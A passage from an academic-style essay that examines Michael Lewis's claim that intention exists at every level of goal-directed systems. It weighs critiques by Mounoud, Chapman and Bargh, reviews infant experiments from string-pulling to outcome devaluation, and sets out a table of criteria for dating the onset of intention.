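Mounoud asks what process could account for the change between Level I and Level V. Mounoud rules out consciousness, because Lewis gives it no part in the development of intention, and memory, on the ground that it mostly just grows. Lewis does say that memory changes in quality as well as in amount, so ruling it out is open to doubt. That leaves representation, which is absent at the first two levels and appears at Level III, so Lewis has a mixed model of his own. Mounoud concludes that Lewis's article is "a long detour" that replaces the absence of intention with the absence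 of representation.

Lewis's argument from creation applies to this step. An inner state that stands for a face is a mental state, and the infant at Level III has such states while the newborn has none. If nobody can explain how mental states arise where there were none, then nobody can explain how an infant reaches Level III.

Lewis does outline how it might happen, through repeated association and better memory. The outline is reasonable, but it explains a new mental ability by simpler abilities the infant already had, and a defender of Piaget can explain intention the same way. Lewis also weakens the case against Piaget by describing the association between action and result in Piaget's earliest circular reactions as "the simplest of mental representations". By that description, Piaget's infant already has something mental before she intends anything.

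Another reply would be to put representation at Level I after all. Lewis leaves some room for this, since he says that Level I has no mental representation "except as desires can be represented" and refers to the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who thought that some emotional behaviour comes with built-in representations that may precede perception and thought. Mounoud would probably welcome this reply, because he thinks infants are born with procedural representations, which guide action without being open to reflection, as knowing how to ride a bicycle does. Infants only later build declarative representations, which are more like knowing that a bicycle has two wheels. But Mounoud is writing about human newborns, and he traces their first representations to evolution and the growth of the embryo. Lewis also places cells at Level I, so he would need a separate argument to show that a T-cell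 has representations.

Lewis could also say that he meant only to avoid creating *intention*, and that other abilities can begin at any point. He exempts intention from having a beginning because it is a property of the mind, like believing. But someone who believes there is butter in the refrigerator represents the butter as being there. If there are no representations at Level I, there are no beliefs of this kind either, so believing has to begin later. Being a property of the mind therefore doesn't exempt anything from having a beginning.

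So Lewis can explain the step to Level III, but only with the sort of explanation he won't accept from Piaget. Newborns may still have intentions, but he loses the main advantage he claimed for saying so. The remaining disagreement is also smaller than it first appeared. Anyone who thinks that an intention must represent its goal can read Lewis's table as a mixed model in which intention begins at Level III. On Mounoud's estimate of the ages, that would be after the first six or seven weeks, whereas Piaget puts the start of intention at eight months at the earliest.

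*Intentions and programs* describes a hierarchy of programs connected with intentions, which runs from the level of everyday talk down to the level of neurons. Somewhere in this hierarchy there is a threshold below which we can still describe what happens but can no longer speak of intentions. For instance, we might say that a woman is fetching butter, that she is walking to the refrigerator, that she is lifting her left foot, and that certain nerve cells are firing. At least the first two descriptions give something she intends, and the last doesn't. These descriptions are of one person at one time, so they don't show when a child's intentions begin. But they do show that Lewis needs a further argument to get from "there are ordered levels" to "there is intention at every level."

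### What a leaf could want

If every intention contains a desire, Lewis's leaf must have one, and it is hard to say what that could mean.

He describes desire at Level I in two different ways. In some sentences, desire is a feeling, and organisms do what feels good and avoid what feels bad. In others, it is a state of approach or avoidance, and "biological information" defines what counts as pleasure or pain.

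If desire is a feeling, the all-systems view implies that leaves and cells have feelings, and Lewis has no evidence for that. If desire is only a tendency to approach some things and avoid others, a leaf has it, but so does every goal-directed system, because tending towards something is what makes a system goal-directed. At the lowest level, the thesis would then be little more than a tautology, so it would have no counterexamples and we would learn nothing about leaves from it. Lewis comes close to this reading when he writes that at Level I "necessity, intention, and emotion are equivalent" and that necessity is synonymous with adaptation.

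Mounoud says the thesis is unlikely to cause much debate if it covers only systems with desires or emotions. That seems right, so much of the interest of Lewis's view comes from systems that have neither.

Lewis could appeal to a less demanding idea of emotion. He cites the psychologist Robert Plutchik, who listed eight patterns of behaviour that help all organisms to survive, such as rejection, protection and exploration. An emotion accompanies each pattern, so that disgust goes with rejection and fear with protection. This may not show that a plant which folds its leaves when touched is afraid, even if it is protecting itself. As Lewis reports the theory, the patterns are the basis of the emotions that we recognise in humans and animals, and an organism may have the patterns without the emotions.

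On a more promising reading, desire is something between a feeling and a bare tendency. Hunger is an example. An animal can be hungry when it isn't eating and there is no food in sight. Its hunger makes it search for food, work harder for the food it finds, and ignore things it would otherwise explore. We can identify hunger by these effects without knowing what it feels like, and it helps explain why the animal now goes to food it ignored an hour ago. If Lewis meant desire in this sense, his thesis would have real content without committing him to feelings in plants, but it would no longer be true of all goal-directed systems. A simple thermostat has nothing comparable to hunger, since its setting does only one thing. Lewis would then have a threshold between systems that have desires and systems that merely tend towards an end.

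Even a system with desires may not have intentions. David Charles (1989), in a chapter called *Intention*, says that according to commonsense psychology, very young children and some animals have beliefs and desires and act intentionally, but lack intentions. He asks what forming an intention adds. If common sense is right, Lewis could prove that a two-month-old wants the picture back, and even that she pulls the string intentionally, without proving that she has an intention.

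Ordinary speech suggests part of an answer to Charles's question. Malle and Knobe (2001) study how people use the concepts of desire and intention to interpret one another's behaviour, leaving aside what desires and intentions ultimately are. The two concepts seem to work differently. A woman can want her brother to recover from an illness, but she can only intend to do something about it, such as driving him to the hospital. She can also want both to spend Saturday at the coast and to spend it at home, but once she intends to go to the coast, she has settled the matter and can look up the trains. Lewis's suggestion that desire and intention may be synonymous can't account for this settling. That might not matter for newborns, who presumably settle very little, but their settling so little is a reason to doubt that they have intentions as well as desires.

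### The missing criterion

A behavioural criterion for intention might let us avoid these questions about words, but Mounoud complains that Lewis gives none. Mounoud adds that Lewis doesn't discuss the criteria that other developmental psychologists, such as Jerome Bruner and Henry Wellman, had used.

The complaint is slightly too strong, because Lewis does treat the string-pullers' surprise and joy as a sign of the step from Level II to Level III. But these reactions can only distinguish levels of intention in a creature with an expressive face. They can't show whether there is any intention at Level I, and the test can't be applied to leaves.

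The gap follows from the thesis. If goal-directedness is enough for intention, then showing that a system is goal-directed shows that it has intentions, and nothing else it does could count against this. Lewis can define "intention" this way, but he can't then treat the result as a finding about infants.

Mounoud's discussion of Piaget may be a better starting point. He connects intention with object permanence, the ability to treat an object as still there when it is out of view, because behaviour that reveals it is clearly directed at a goal. Piaget thought this ability takes several forms, from the newborn's search for the nipple to the older child's treatment of objects as existing independently.

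Lewis could use this to grade intentions by what a creature does when its goal is missing. A newborn searches while she is touching the breast, a ten-month-old looks under a cushion, and an adult who finds the refrigerator empty goes to the shop. This grading would fit the idea of levels well, and researchers could check it. But Lewis would have to give up some of his examples, since a beating heart doesn't search for anything. He would also have to say whether a leaf that grows towards a gap in the shade is searching, and he probably couldn't do that without saying more about what search involves.

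### Clear cases and stretched words

Chapman (1990), in *Intention, Intentionality, and the Constructive Character of Scientific Knowledge*, has a different reason for thinking that Lewis has put the lower limit of intention in the wrong place. He starts from behaviour that nearly everyone agrees is unintended. Fairly typical examples are reflexes, tropisms (in which a plant or simple animal turns towards or away from something such as light) and the behaviour of servomechanisms (machines that correct themselves by feedback). He calls a theory on which all of these are intentional "unreasonable".

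This is partly an appeal to usage, and usage can be wrong. For most of history, people would have named the Sun as a clear example of something that isn't a star. Astronomers were right to overrule them, because the Sun turned out to be the same kind of object as the stars, only much closer. Lewis could say that he is overruling us about reflexes in the same way. But astronomers had discovered what the Sun and the stars have in common, and could use it to explain a great deal. Lewis shows only that his leaf and a woman fetching butter are both goal-directed, which we already knew and already had a word for.

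Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives a reason to think that the difference goes deeper than usage. Bennett has some sympathy for Dennett's habit of treating thermostats as if they had beliefs, and thinks we can learn something from it. But he also thinks there is something wrong with it, because a single kind of causal mechanism explains everything a thermostat does that we might describe in terms of goals.

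A person trying to get butter is different in this respect. Her muscles work differently when she walks round a chair, opens a drawer or asks her neighbour for some, and we can't explain why these mechanisms belong together just by listing them. We also have to mention the butter. By this test a blink is like the thermostat, and a leaf may be too if one process of growth accounts for all its turning. Chapman's clear cases would then have something in common besides our reluctance to call them intentional.

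A drawback of the test is that its result depends on how finely we divide mechanisms. A very detailed account of a blink might include several causal chains, and a very general account of the butter-seeker might include only one, "her brain moves her body". So the test probably gives clear cases at the two ends and unclear ones in between, but that is all Chapman needs.

He also accuses Lewis of confusing intention with aboutness, and a sentence in Lewis's article supports the charge. Explaining Searle's view that an action has a mental part and a physical part, Lewis says that the mental part is an intention "because it is about something". But beliefs and memories are about things too. The sentence also raises a problem for Level I. If an intention has to be about something, and Level I has no representations apart from desires, then the newborn's global good and bad feelings have to be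 about something by themselves. Perhaps a newborn's distress is about her hunger, but it's just as natural to say that hunger causes it.

Chapman's remaining charge is that Lewis avoids the problem of novelty, which is how development produces something new. Lewis did set out to avoid this problem, but if Mounoud is right about representation, it still arises, two levels later.

Chapman would keep Lewis's levels. He sympathises with the wish to find what reflexes and human plans have in common, and thinks the levels add a good deal to Piaget's stages, particularly about emotion. He would read them, like Piaget's stages, as a series from clearly unintended to clearly intended behaviour. He thinks psychologists should develop new concepts to describe what links the two ends, and keep the usual meaning of "intention".

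This seems the better policy. Biologists can already call a leaf's growth persistent or plastic, and these words let them compare the leaf with a person without deciding whether the leaf intends anything. Almost everything Lewis says about the growth of memory and emotion would still hold. But Chapman specifies only what kind of concept to look for in the middle of the series. The harder task is to supply the concepts themselves, which a psychologist needs in order to decide what to say about a six-month-old.

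### Goals that nobody decided to pursue

The objections so far concern infants, plants and machines. The social psychologist John Bargh raised doubts about adults, concluding in his commentary *Goal ≠ Intent* that goal-directed thought and behavior are often unintentional.

In Bargh's wider research, this claim rests on an account of how goals become automatic. Suppose a student decides to do her best in every exam. In her memory, the goal of doing well becomes linked with the features of exam rooms. After enough repetitions, the room alone can activate the goal, which then guides what she notices and does without her deciding to pursue it. William James had already written in 1890 that conscious choice drops out of a sequence once it is no longer needed. Bargh's account reverses the direction of Lewis's levels, because the conscious aim comes first and the automatic one develops out of it.

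Bargh and others tried to produce this effect in the laboratory by "priming", which means exposing people to words or situations connected with a goal without telling them why. They reported that primed people formed impressions, memorised, competed or cooperated much as they would have if they had chosen to. In a well-known experiment published in 2001, Bargh and colleagues gave students a word puzzle. Students whose puzzle contained words such as "strive" and "attain" then did better on further puzzles than the others.

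This evidence is weaker than it once looked. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues reported two attempts to repeat the finding about achievement words, with 98 and 66 participants, and neither showed the effect. But when Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies of word priming in 2016, they found a small average effect on behaviour, about a third of a standard deviation, which was larger when people valued the goal. They thought that selective publication explained little of it. Still, the average could be positive even if many of the individual results wouldn't replicate, and the failures should make us reluctant to base a view about intention on any single priming experiment.

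But Bargh's conclusion doesn't depend on these experiments. A woman sets out for the shop on Saturday and finds herself on the road to her office. She has kept to her lane, stopped at the lights and steered round a parked van, so her driving has been well directed towards the office, even though she didn't intend to go there.

Lewis has an answer to this case and to priming. He separates intention from consciousness, so he can accept every result that Bargh reported and say that the people had intentions they were unaware of. His Level II describes goals that an event sets off without any decision, as when one person's yawn makes another person yawn. But doing well in an examination is a complex goal that the student must be able to represent, and she may try several ways of reaching it, which are marks of Level IV. If priming works at all, it produces goals that belong to Level IV by their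 content and to Level II by the way they begin, and Lewis would have to say which of these decides the level.

His answer also leaves him with less use for the word "unintentional". Lewis observes that we have no difficulty understanding that intentional violence is worse than unintentional violence. He mentions someone who says he didn't realise he was angry and didn't intend to push the other person away. On the all-systems view, the push was intentional if it was directed at a goal, so the person he pushed can't excuse it as unintentional. She would have to ask at what level he intended it and whether he was aware of what he was doing. Those are sensible questions, but people ordinarily ask them by asking whether he meant to do it.

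## What experiments with infants show

A two-month-old can't tell us whether she meant to bring back a picture, so experimenters have to find a situation in which an infant who intends a result would behave differently from one who has merely learned a movement. Lewis thought his string-pulling experiment came close to creating such a situation.

### The string-pulling study

Lewis and two co-workers published the experiment in two papers in 1990, one about the infants' pulling and the other about their facial expressions. Eighty infants took part, twenty each at 2, 4, 6 and 8 months of age. *Violation of Expectancy and Frustration in Early Infancy* (Alessandri, Sullivan and Lewis, 1990) reports that 48 of them could turn on the picture and the song by pulling a string. The other 32 were "yoked" controls, who saw and heard just as much of the picture and the song but couldn't affect either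 by moving.

Each session began with a two-minute baseline, in which pulling the string did nothing. Then the experimenters switched the effect on, and all the infants with working strings learned to produce it within three minutes. In the extinction phase that followed, pulling had no effect for two minutes. Finally, the string worked again for three minutes.

According to Lewis, the infants pulled 154% more during extinction, after the string stopped working, than while it worked, and 376% more than at baseline. An infant who pulled twice a minute at baseline would therefore pull just under four times a minute while the string worked, and nine or ten times a minute during extinction. When the picture and song returned, pulling fell back to its earlier level.

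The controls lost the picture and song too, yet their arm movements didn't change from one phase to the next, so losing something pleasant isn't enough to produce the rise. The other infants moved both arms at first, but as they learned, they moved the arm with the string more and the other arm less. During extinction, only the arm with the string sped up, so they weren't just thrashing about.

Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan used a coding system called MAX in *Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants* (1990). Coders go through a video frame by frame and record the position of the brows, eyes and mouth, and a formula assigns an emotion to each combination. Infants with working strings showed more interest and joy during learning and more anger during extinction. Anger tended to occur with pulling.

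It is less certain that these faces expressed anger. In 1992, Harriet Oster and colleagues showed pictures of infants' faces to adults who didn't know the MAX formulas. The adults agreed with the formulas about joy, but they saw the "angry" faces as distress or a mixture of emotions. Facial expressions may also be a poor guide to whether an infant's expectations have failed. In *Beyond surprise* (2004), Scherer, Zentner and Stern electronically altered an experimenter's voice in front of 58 infants aged 5 to 14 months. The infants reliably froze and changed where they were looking, but their faces and voices didn't change reliably. An altered voice isn't much like a string that stops working, so this doesn't contradict Lewis's result. His argument may still hold if the infants he studied were upset rather than angry.

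Lewis emphasizes that age made little difference. Older infants pulled more in every phase, but the proportional rise from baseline to extinction was similar, at 344% for the two-month-olds and 393% for the eight-month-olds. Only about a dozen infants at each age had working strings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. On Piaget's account, some of the eight-month-olds were also starting to act intentionally, and none of the two-month-olds were. If he was right, the rise in pulling doesn't reflect that change. We would expect similar rises whether all these infants intended to bring the picture back or none of them needed an intention to pull harder.

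Lewis had planned to switch the effect off a second time. Only 40% of the infants lasted long enough, but those who did responded as they had the first time, pulling more and looking angrier until the string worked again.

### Whether a habit can grow stronger without its reward

Lewis argued that a mere habit shouldn't grow stronger once its reward stops. But researchers who train animals have often seen learned actions increase temporarily at that point, which they call an extinction burst. *Intravenous fentanyl self-administration in male and female C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice* reports that mice trained to press a lever for the opioid fentanyl pressed it more than before in the first session after the lever stopped working, and much less by the seventh. Lewis's extinction phase lasted two minutes, so we can't tell whether the infants would soon have given up too.

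Extinction bursts are less common than textbooks once suggested. Lerman and Iwata (1995), in *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment*, found bursts in 24% of 113 data sets from the treatment of behaviour disorders. Bursts were rarer still when therapists combined extinction with another procedure. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2022), in *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts*, note that estimates differ widely between studies.

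The definition accounts for some of this. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* points out that Lerman and Iwata counted a burst only if responding rose above its highest level during baseline, when the behaviour was still rewarded. This rule would exclude many smaller rises. A burst that lasts a minute can also disappear in the average for an hour. Other researchers measure the force of responses instead of their frequency. *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* compares the force of button presses in the first minute of extinction with the force in the last minute of reward. Some participants also pressed unusually hard after an ordinary break, while the button still worked, so a brief surge may not be a reaction to losing a reward.

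Lewis reports averages for groups of infants, measured over a couple of minutes, so we can't compare his 154% directly with Lerman and Iwata's 24%. But learned actions sometimes increase when the reward stops, and a mechanist who can explain why this happens in mice can try the same explanation for infants.

One explanation is frustration. In the 1950s the psychologist Abram Amsel proposed that an animal that expects a reward and doesn't get it enters an unpleasant state, which makes it act more vigorously. The most vigorous action will usually be the one it has just learned, so frustration could explain why only one of the infant's arms sped up. Lewis's complaint that frustration adds too many structures seems too harsh, since Amsel proposed it to explain how rats behave, decades before anyone applied it to these infants. But the complaint has some merit, because an infant can be frustrated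 in Amsel's sense only if she expects the picture and dislikes its absence. A learning theorist who explains her pulling by frustration therefore accepts that she has two of the ingredients of an intention, and denies only that she pulls *in order to* get the picture back.

Lewis compares the infants to an adult who bangs a pay telephone after losing a coin in it. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't favour his side, because some people bang the telephone thinking this might release the coin, others bang it because they are annoyed, and the banging looks much the same.

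The infant might also pull more without being frustrated. While the string works, she spends part of her time watching the picture, and she may not pull while she watches. When the picture stops coming, she has more time to pull, so her rate goes up even if she is no more eager than before. But if she pulls at a constant rate whenever she isn't watching, a rise of 154% means that she spent about 61% of the learning phase watching, which is a lot for a picture that appeared only briefly after each pull. The controls also count against this explanation, because they watched the same picture and their arm movements didn't increase when it stopped. More time for pulling might explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it.

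So Lewis is right that habit alone can't explain his result, but habit combined with frustration might. Fisher and colleagues say that the basic processes behind extinction bursts remain poorly understood, so it is risky to base any theory of infants on them.

### A simulated infant

Another way to test whether a behaviour requires a mental capacity is to build a system without that capacity and see if it behaves the same way. Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues did this for the sense of agency in *Can infants' sense of agency be found in their behavior?* (2018). They take this sense to require representing one's own action as the cause of an effect. Many psychologists had credited young infants with it because of experiments in which a ribbon connects an infant's arm or leg to a mobile hanging above her. Infants move the connected limb more and more, as Lewis's infants did while the string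 worked.

The researchers simulated the experiment with an artificial infant, or "babybot", which had no representation of cause and effect. The babybot also came to move the connected limb more than the others. A program could do this by moving its limbs at random and, whenever the mobile moves, becoming slightly more likely to repeat whatever it did last. If only the left leg is tied to the mobile, left kicks will get this boost most often, and soon the program will kick mainly with its left leg, without ever storing the information that kicking moves the mobile.

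Lewis wrote that the infants could have stopped pulling if they liked, so continuing reflected a desire to continue. But the babybot also continues, and because it has no desires, this removes one piece of evidence for early intention.

But when the researchers disconnected the mobile, the babybot didn't show the further rise in movement that infants sometimes show. The imaginary program wouldn't either, since it gets no more boosts without the mobile. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues suggest that the rise *may* require an ability to learn about causes, and they recommend it as a better subject for study. This somewhat supports Lewis, who argued in 1990 that a habit couldn't explain the same rise. However, the simulation shows only that one simple mechanism fails to produce it. Someone could add a rule that makes the babybot repeat its strongest movement whenever an expected effect fails to occur.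 The babybot would then show the rise, but few people would say that it had begun to intend anything.

A later study, *From movement to action* (Zaadnoordijk, van Pelt and Hunnius, 2020), looked for a sign of expectation in infants' brains. Infants aged 3 to 4.5 months could produce sights and sounds by moving a limb. The researchers then broke this connection while recording electrical activity from the scalp, looking for a mismatch negativity, a small change in the recording that follows an unexpected event. Only some infants showed it, and they also had a larger burst of movement in the connected limb. The researchers conclude that a sense of agency is only beginning to emerge at this age.

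The connection between the two measures is good evidence that the burst is related to a failed expectation. It is weaker evidence about what the other infants lacked, because recordings from babies are noisy and may have hidden a response in some of them. Researchers have also recorded a mismatch negativity in sleeping newborns when a repeated tone changes, so the response doesn't require an intention. And if the sense of agency is only emerging at three or four months, it is hard to explain why Lewis's two-month-olds reacted almost as strongly as his eight-month-olds.

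The burst may also depend on what the infant does and on how long she has been able to produce the effect. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (March 2026) tested thirty infants aged five to six months with a toy monkey that moved its head and repeated whatever sound the infant made. Over three minutes with the monkey, the rate at which the infants made sounds rose by about 5% every fifteen seconds. After the experimenter secretly switched it off, they seemed to make sounds more often and then less often, but the pattern wasn't statistically significant.

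This result is weak evidence against early intention. The study was small, and the researchers excluded another 24 infants who became too upset to continue, possibly including some who minded most when the monkey stopped answering. The evidence that the infants had learned anything is also fragile, since the increase was no longer significant when the researchers left out the first fifteen seconds. In an earlier study that Diprossimo and colleagues discuss, seven-month-olds who had twenty minutes to learn did make more sounds when the responses stopped.

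### A sudden change in kicking

If infants discover that they control a mobile, some might suddenly change their behaviour. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, looked for such a change in 16 infants who were about a hundred days old. They attached ribbons to one foot so that stronger kicks made the mobile turn faster, and used cameras to track the feet and the mobile a hundred times a second.

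Before attaching the ribbons, the experimenters moved the mobile themselves. At first, this reduced the infants' foot movement by 34%, although most learning theorists had assumed that a moving mobile is a reward. Movement stayed low in the first minute after the experimenters connected the ribbons. In the infants' busiest minute with the ribbons on, the foot covered about 10.1 metres, compared with 6.4 in the first minute.

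The infants alternated between short bursts of movement and pauses, each usually lasting a few seconds. Sloan and colleagues think the pauses matter because a baby who never stopped kicking couldn't tell whether she or something else was moving the mobile. By pausing, she can find out that it stays still when she does, but it doesn't follow that she pauses in order to find this out. Sloan and colleagues also describe the pausing partly as a freezing response to the mobile's unfamiliar movement.

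To find a moment of discovery, the researchers looked for the point at which each infant's activity increased fastest. One boy's kicking increased sharply after about 95 seconds, while one girl's activity was still rising in small steps after six minutes. Both would simply count as having learned under the usual criterion, a 50% increase over baseline. The infants whose activity rose enough for the analysis fell into three groups, with sharp rises early, midway or late in the session. Earlier rises tended to be larger.

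Sloan and colleagues describe the sudden change as a phase transition, like the abrupt shifts in many physical systems, and take it as the point at which the infant realises that she can make things happen. The sudden change alone does not establish this, because any uneven record of movement has a steepest point, an infant might suddenly kick much more because she is excited, and a physical system can change abruptly without realising anything. The claim is plausible because other things changed at about the same time. In the boy's case, for example, the connected foot became closely coordinated with the mobile and less closely coordinated with the other foot.

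After the experimenters removed the ribbons, the infants kept moving at about the pace of their busiest minute. Sloan and colleagues say the infants expected the mobile to respond and were trying to get it back. But Lewis himself pointed out that a habit can also outlast its reward. The infants' activity had been rising while the ribbons were on, so a habit that was still growing might also have kept them moving at that pace when the reward stopped.

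The infant learns within minutes that she can move *this* mobile, but the mixed model concerns when she becomes able to intend anything, so the experiment does not directly show intention emerging. An adult who tries the switches in an unfamiliar hotel room also discovers suddenly which one works the lamp, and she already had intentions. Sloan is more cautious about the wider meaning, saying in Florida Atlantic University's *That a-ha moment* that many such experiences probably build up to a stable sense of being an agent.

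Lewis and Sloan also differ about what an explanation should contain. Lewis holds that the infant comes to represent the connection between a desire and an event. Vedeler (2015), in *Intentionality during Infancy and Early Childhood, Development of*, contrasts such explanations with dynamic systems accounts, which describe how the infant's movements and surroundings affect each other, without needing to assume that the infant represents a goal. Sloan's measurements of kicks and pauses fit a dynamic systems account well, but they are also consistent with an account based on representations, so they don't show which is correct.

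### Control of movement before and just after birth

Other researchers put the beginning much earlier than two months. Their evidence is mostly about how very young infants control single movements.

Audrey van der Meer and colleagues reported in 1995 that newborns work to keep a hand in view. The babies lay on their backs with their heads turned to one side, while small weights pulled their wrists towards their feet. They resisted the pull and kept an arm up when they could see it, but let it sink when they couldn't. A video screen showed some of the babies the arm on the side they weren't facing, and they kept that one up instead. A simple reflex that resists a pull on the wrist would have acted whether or not the baby could see the arm.

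In a second experiment, published in 1997, van der Meer put newborns in a dim room with a narrow beam of light. The babies moved a hand into the beam and began slowing it before it became visible. They couldn't have been reacting to the sight of the hand, so they must have had some way of anticipating where the light was.

Movements before birth show something similar. Fujihira and Taga (2023) note in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* that spontaneous movements begin about seven and a half weeks into pregnancy. In 2006 Masako Myowa-Yamakoshi and Hideko Takeshita reported ultrasound recordings of fetuses opening their mouths before a hand arrived. Stefania Zoia and colleagues followed eight fetuses and found that by 22 weeks their hands moved to the eyes or mouth along a straighter path, at speeds that depended on the destination.

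Jonathan Delafield-Butt and Nivedita Gangopadhyay (2013) built a theory on findings like these. They argue that a movement guided by an anticipation of its effect is already the action of an intentional agent, even in the womb. They call this "sensorimotor intentionality" and hold that it requires no concepts or reflection. At first the infant anticipates only the immediate effect of a single movement. Later she can link movements so that each prepares for the next and the series reaches a distant goal. In their view this structure is continuous from the fetus to the adult.

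Like Lewis's theory, this one gives the youngest infants a simple kind of intention, but it requires anticipation as well as a tendency towards an end. The evidence shows that newborns are better organised than Piaget thought, but anticipation alone is weak evidence of intention. An anti-aircraft predictor like the one Wiener and Bigelow worked on also anticipates, and most people don't think it intends anything. Opening the mouth and raising the hand might also be parts of one built-in pattern in which the mouth opens first. Van der Meer's newborns are harder to explain this way, because they adjusted to weights and lights that could not have been built into the pattern.

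Newborns can also adjust what they do to obtain a particular result. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer let babies less than three days old choose between two recorded voices by varying the pauses between bursts of sucking. For some babies, longer pauses produced their mother's voice and shorter ones another woman's, and for others the rule was reversed. The babies in both groups tended to produce their mother's voice. The researchers later switched the rule for a few babies, who changed their pauses to match. This behavior is more flexible than the fixed series of position, sucking and milk that Piaget had in mind. A mechanist could reply that the mother's voice simply rewards whatever pause came before it, as in the imaginary program above.

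Newborns also fail some experiments of this kind. In 1999 Philippe Rochat and Tricia Striano gave infants a dummy that produced sounds when they sucked on it. Two-month-olds sucked differently when the sounds matched their sucking than when the sounds were random, but newborns didn't. Perhaps newborns notice the effects of their actions only when those effects matter a great deal to them, as a mother's voice does. Or something important may change in the first two months, which the mixed model could allow if Piaget's dates were too late.

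### Using one thing to get another

The evidence that intention begins later comes from experiments with more demanding tasks. In a study published in 1999, the psychologist Peter Willatts followed infants from six to eight months of age. He used the situation Piaget had described with the rug, in which a toy lies out of reach on a cloth.

An infant may get the toy by accident, so Willatts scored whether she kept her eyes on the toy as she pulled the cloth, pulled without stopping to play with the cloth, and took the toy as soon as she could reach it. At six months, infants often got the toy in the course of playing with the cloth. By eight months, many pulled the cloth in and picked up the toy straight away.

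This is better evidence of a separation between means and end than the string is, and the age agrees well with Piaget's. But to pull the cloth in, an infant needs not only an intention but also the ability to control her hands, ignore the interesting fabric, and understand at least roughly that the toy will come with it. A six-month-old might want the toy and intend to get it, but not know how. Willatts's results therefore show that many infants have such intentions by eight months, but don't settle whether younger infants have simpler ones.

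### Whether the child still wants the outcome

None of these experiments separates an action that a child performs for its outcome from one that has become a habit because the outcome rewarded it. Researchers on animal learning test for this difference with a method called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for a certain food. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the food unattractive, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some. Then they return the rat to the lever but withhold the food, because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If the reward has only built up a habit of pressing at the sight of the lever, the habit should be as strong as before, since nothing has weakened it. If the rat presses because it expects the food and wants it, it should now press less.

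Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Anthony Dickinson adapted this experiment for children in 2008. Children between one and four years old learned that touching different pictures on a screen started different cartoon clips. The experimenters then played one clip repeatedly until it became boring, and let the children touch the pictures again without playing any clips. The older children touched the picture for the boring clip less often than the other one. Those under about two didn't make this distinction.

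In 2009 Ben Kenward and colleagues tested children of 14, 19 and 24 months. The children learned to press a button to get an object out of a box. For some of them, the experimenters then made the object more desirable, rather than less. When the object had disappeared, the 24-month-olds who had come to value it more were more likely to press the button than those who hadn't. At 14 and 19 months, increasing the object's value made no difference.

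If we accept this as the test for intention, intention begins at about two, well after the age Piaget gave. A child who passes must be combining what she knows about her action with what she now wants, and it is hard to see how a habit could do this. But failing the test is much less informative. Kenward and colleagues suggest that the younger children may not have learned which object the button produced, may not have come to want it more, or may have done both without combining the two. Only the last would show a gap in the children's ability to act on their desires.

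This also conflicts with what parents see every day. A fourteen-month-old who crawls round a sofa to fetch a ball, and ignores the ball once she has another toy, seems to be acting on what she wants at the moment. Adults sometimes fail such a test too, for example by opening the refrigerator out of habit after a large meal. We would conclude only that the adult had no intention at that moment, not that adults have no intentions at all.

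The test might be most useful with very young infants, who are also the hardest to test. Suppose a two-month-old had a string on each wrist, one that showed a picture and one that played a song. The experimenters could repeat the song until she lost interest, then switch off both strings. If she then pulled mostly on the picture string, that would be evidence against the frustrated-habit explanation, since both habits would have had the same training. If she pulled both equally, she might still want the picture but have trouble remembering which string was which.

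Kenward and colleagues also distinguish two senses of "goal-directed", which removes some of the conflict between early and late dates. The term can describe the control of a movement towards a target, and in this sense they think even newborns are goal-directed. It can also describe the decision to pursue that target, which depends on wanting an outcome and knowing how to get it. Van der Meer's newborns and Klossek's three-year-olds therefore aren't evidence for competing dates. Lewis and Delafield-Butt think that control of movement is already enough for a simple intention, while someone who thinks of an intention as a decision will require more than that.

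### How the date depends on the criterion

Zaadnoordijk, Hunnius and colleagues similarly argue in *What senses of agency can infants have?* that we can't study how the feeling of doing something develops without first saying what we mean by it. The most demanding abilities require a child to reflect on her own actions. *Intentional binding effect in children* describes work by Thomas Shultz and colleagues in which five-year-olds could tell a voluntary leg movement from a knee-jerk reflex. This shows when children understand intention, but it doesn't show when they first have intentions.

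The table lists the main criteria in order of age. Each age is the youngest reported for the behaviour in the studies above, but infants may meet some of the criteria earlier.

| Criterion | Age first met | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The mouth opens before the hand reaches it | Before birth | The parts of a movement are coordinated in advance, possibly by a built-in pattern |
| Sucking changes to produce a particular voice | First three days, in DeCasper and Fifer's study | The newborn learns from a result and can adjust when the rule changes |
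| The infant holds up an arm only when she can see it | First weeks, in van der Meer's study | She uses sight to control a movement, which is more than a simple reflex |
| An action becomes more frequent while it has an effect | 2 months with the string, in the study by Alessandri and colleagues | She has learned, but the babybot does the same without representing causes |
| The action increases further when the effect stops | 2 months with the string, but less clearly at 5 to 6 months in the study by Diprossimo and colleagues | She probably expected the effect; frustration could explain the rest |
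| The brain responds to the loss of the effect, and the burst is larger | 3 to 4.5 months in some infants, according to van Pelt and Hunnius | The burst is connected with a failed expectation |
| Kicking increases abruptly | 3 to 4 months in some infants, according to Sloan and colleagues | She may have discovered that she controls the mobile |
| The infant pulls a cloth and immediately takes the toy on it | About 8 months, in Willatts's study | She does one thing for the sake of another |
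| The action depends on the present value of its outcome | About 2 years, in the studies by Klossek and Kenward | She acts on what she wants now and what she knows about her action |
| The child tells a voluntary movement from a reflex | 5 years, in Shultz's study | She understands what it is to do something on purpose |

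## Cells, plants and animals: where later theories draw the line

Which species count as having intentions also depends on the criterion. Lewis attributed intentions to a T-cell and a leaf because he asked only whether they had goals. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed more exact criteria since 1990, but most are for aboutness or agency rather than intention. A theory can therefore attribute either of these to bacteria without implying that they intend to do anything.

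Three cases make the theories easier to compare.

- A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims up a sugar gradient. It swims straight for a moment, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. If there is more sugar now than there was a few seconds ago, it puts off the next tumble, so it gradually drifts towards the sugar.
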